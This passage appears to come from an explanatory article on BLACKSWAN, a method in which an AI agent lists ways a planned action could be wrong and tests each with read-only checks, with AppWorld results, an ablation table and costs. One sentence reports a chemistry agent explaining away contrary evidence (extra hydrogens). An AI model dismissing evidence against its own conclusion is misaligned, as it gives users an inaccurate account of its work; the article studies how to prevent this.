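2. **Suspect.** It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, such as "somebody on the guest list did not come". It has to finish the list before looking for new evidence.
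3. **Test.** It checks each suspicion using actions that only read information. If it finds the cancellation, it drops the action and drafts another.

Oh and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as payments and messages. On the harder tasks, BLACKSWAN succeeded 85 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for an agent without checking. The best published result from a rival method that looks for evidence in favour of an action was 70 per cent.

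A further experiment, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, separated two features of the method:

| | Writes its list before testing | Forms its ideas while testing |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Asks what the action needs to be right | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for mistakes helped only when the agent first had to commit to a list of doubts. An agent that raises doubts as it goes may settle on ones it can easily dismiss. The ester agent in the chemistry runs had no such list when it explained away the extra hydrogens.

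On three of the four models tested, the method costs between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as running the agent without checks. It also depends on the language model to generate the right explanation. The agent can add explanations that nobody gave it, but it won't check for a cancelled guest unless the model proposes that possibility.

BLACKSWAN also lets an action go ahead when the agent can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion. This is sensible if the action is easy to undo. If the action is a payment, an unresolved doubt is a good reason to ask the user, and the agent can tell them what the doubt is and where it has already looked. The current program does not do this, but Oh and colleagues propose a version that would consult the user when the same suspicion keeps coming back, because searching cannot settle what an ambiguous instruction meant.
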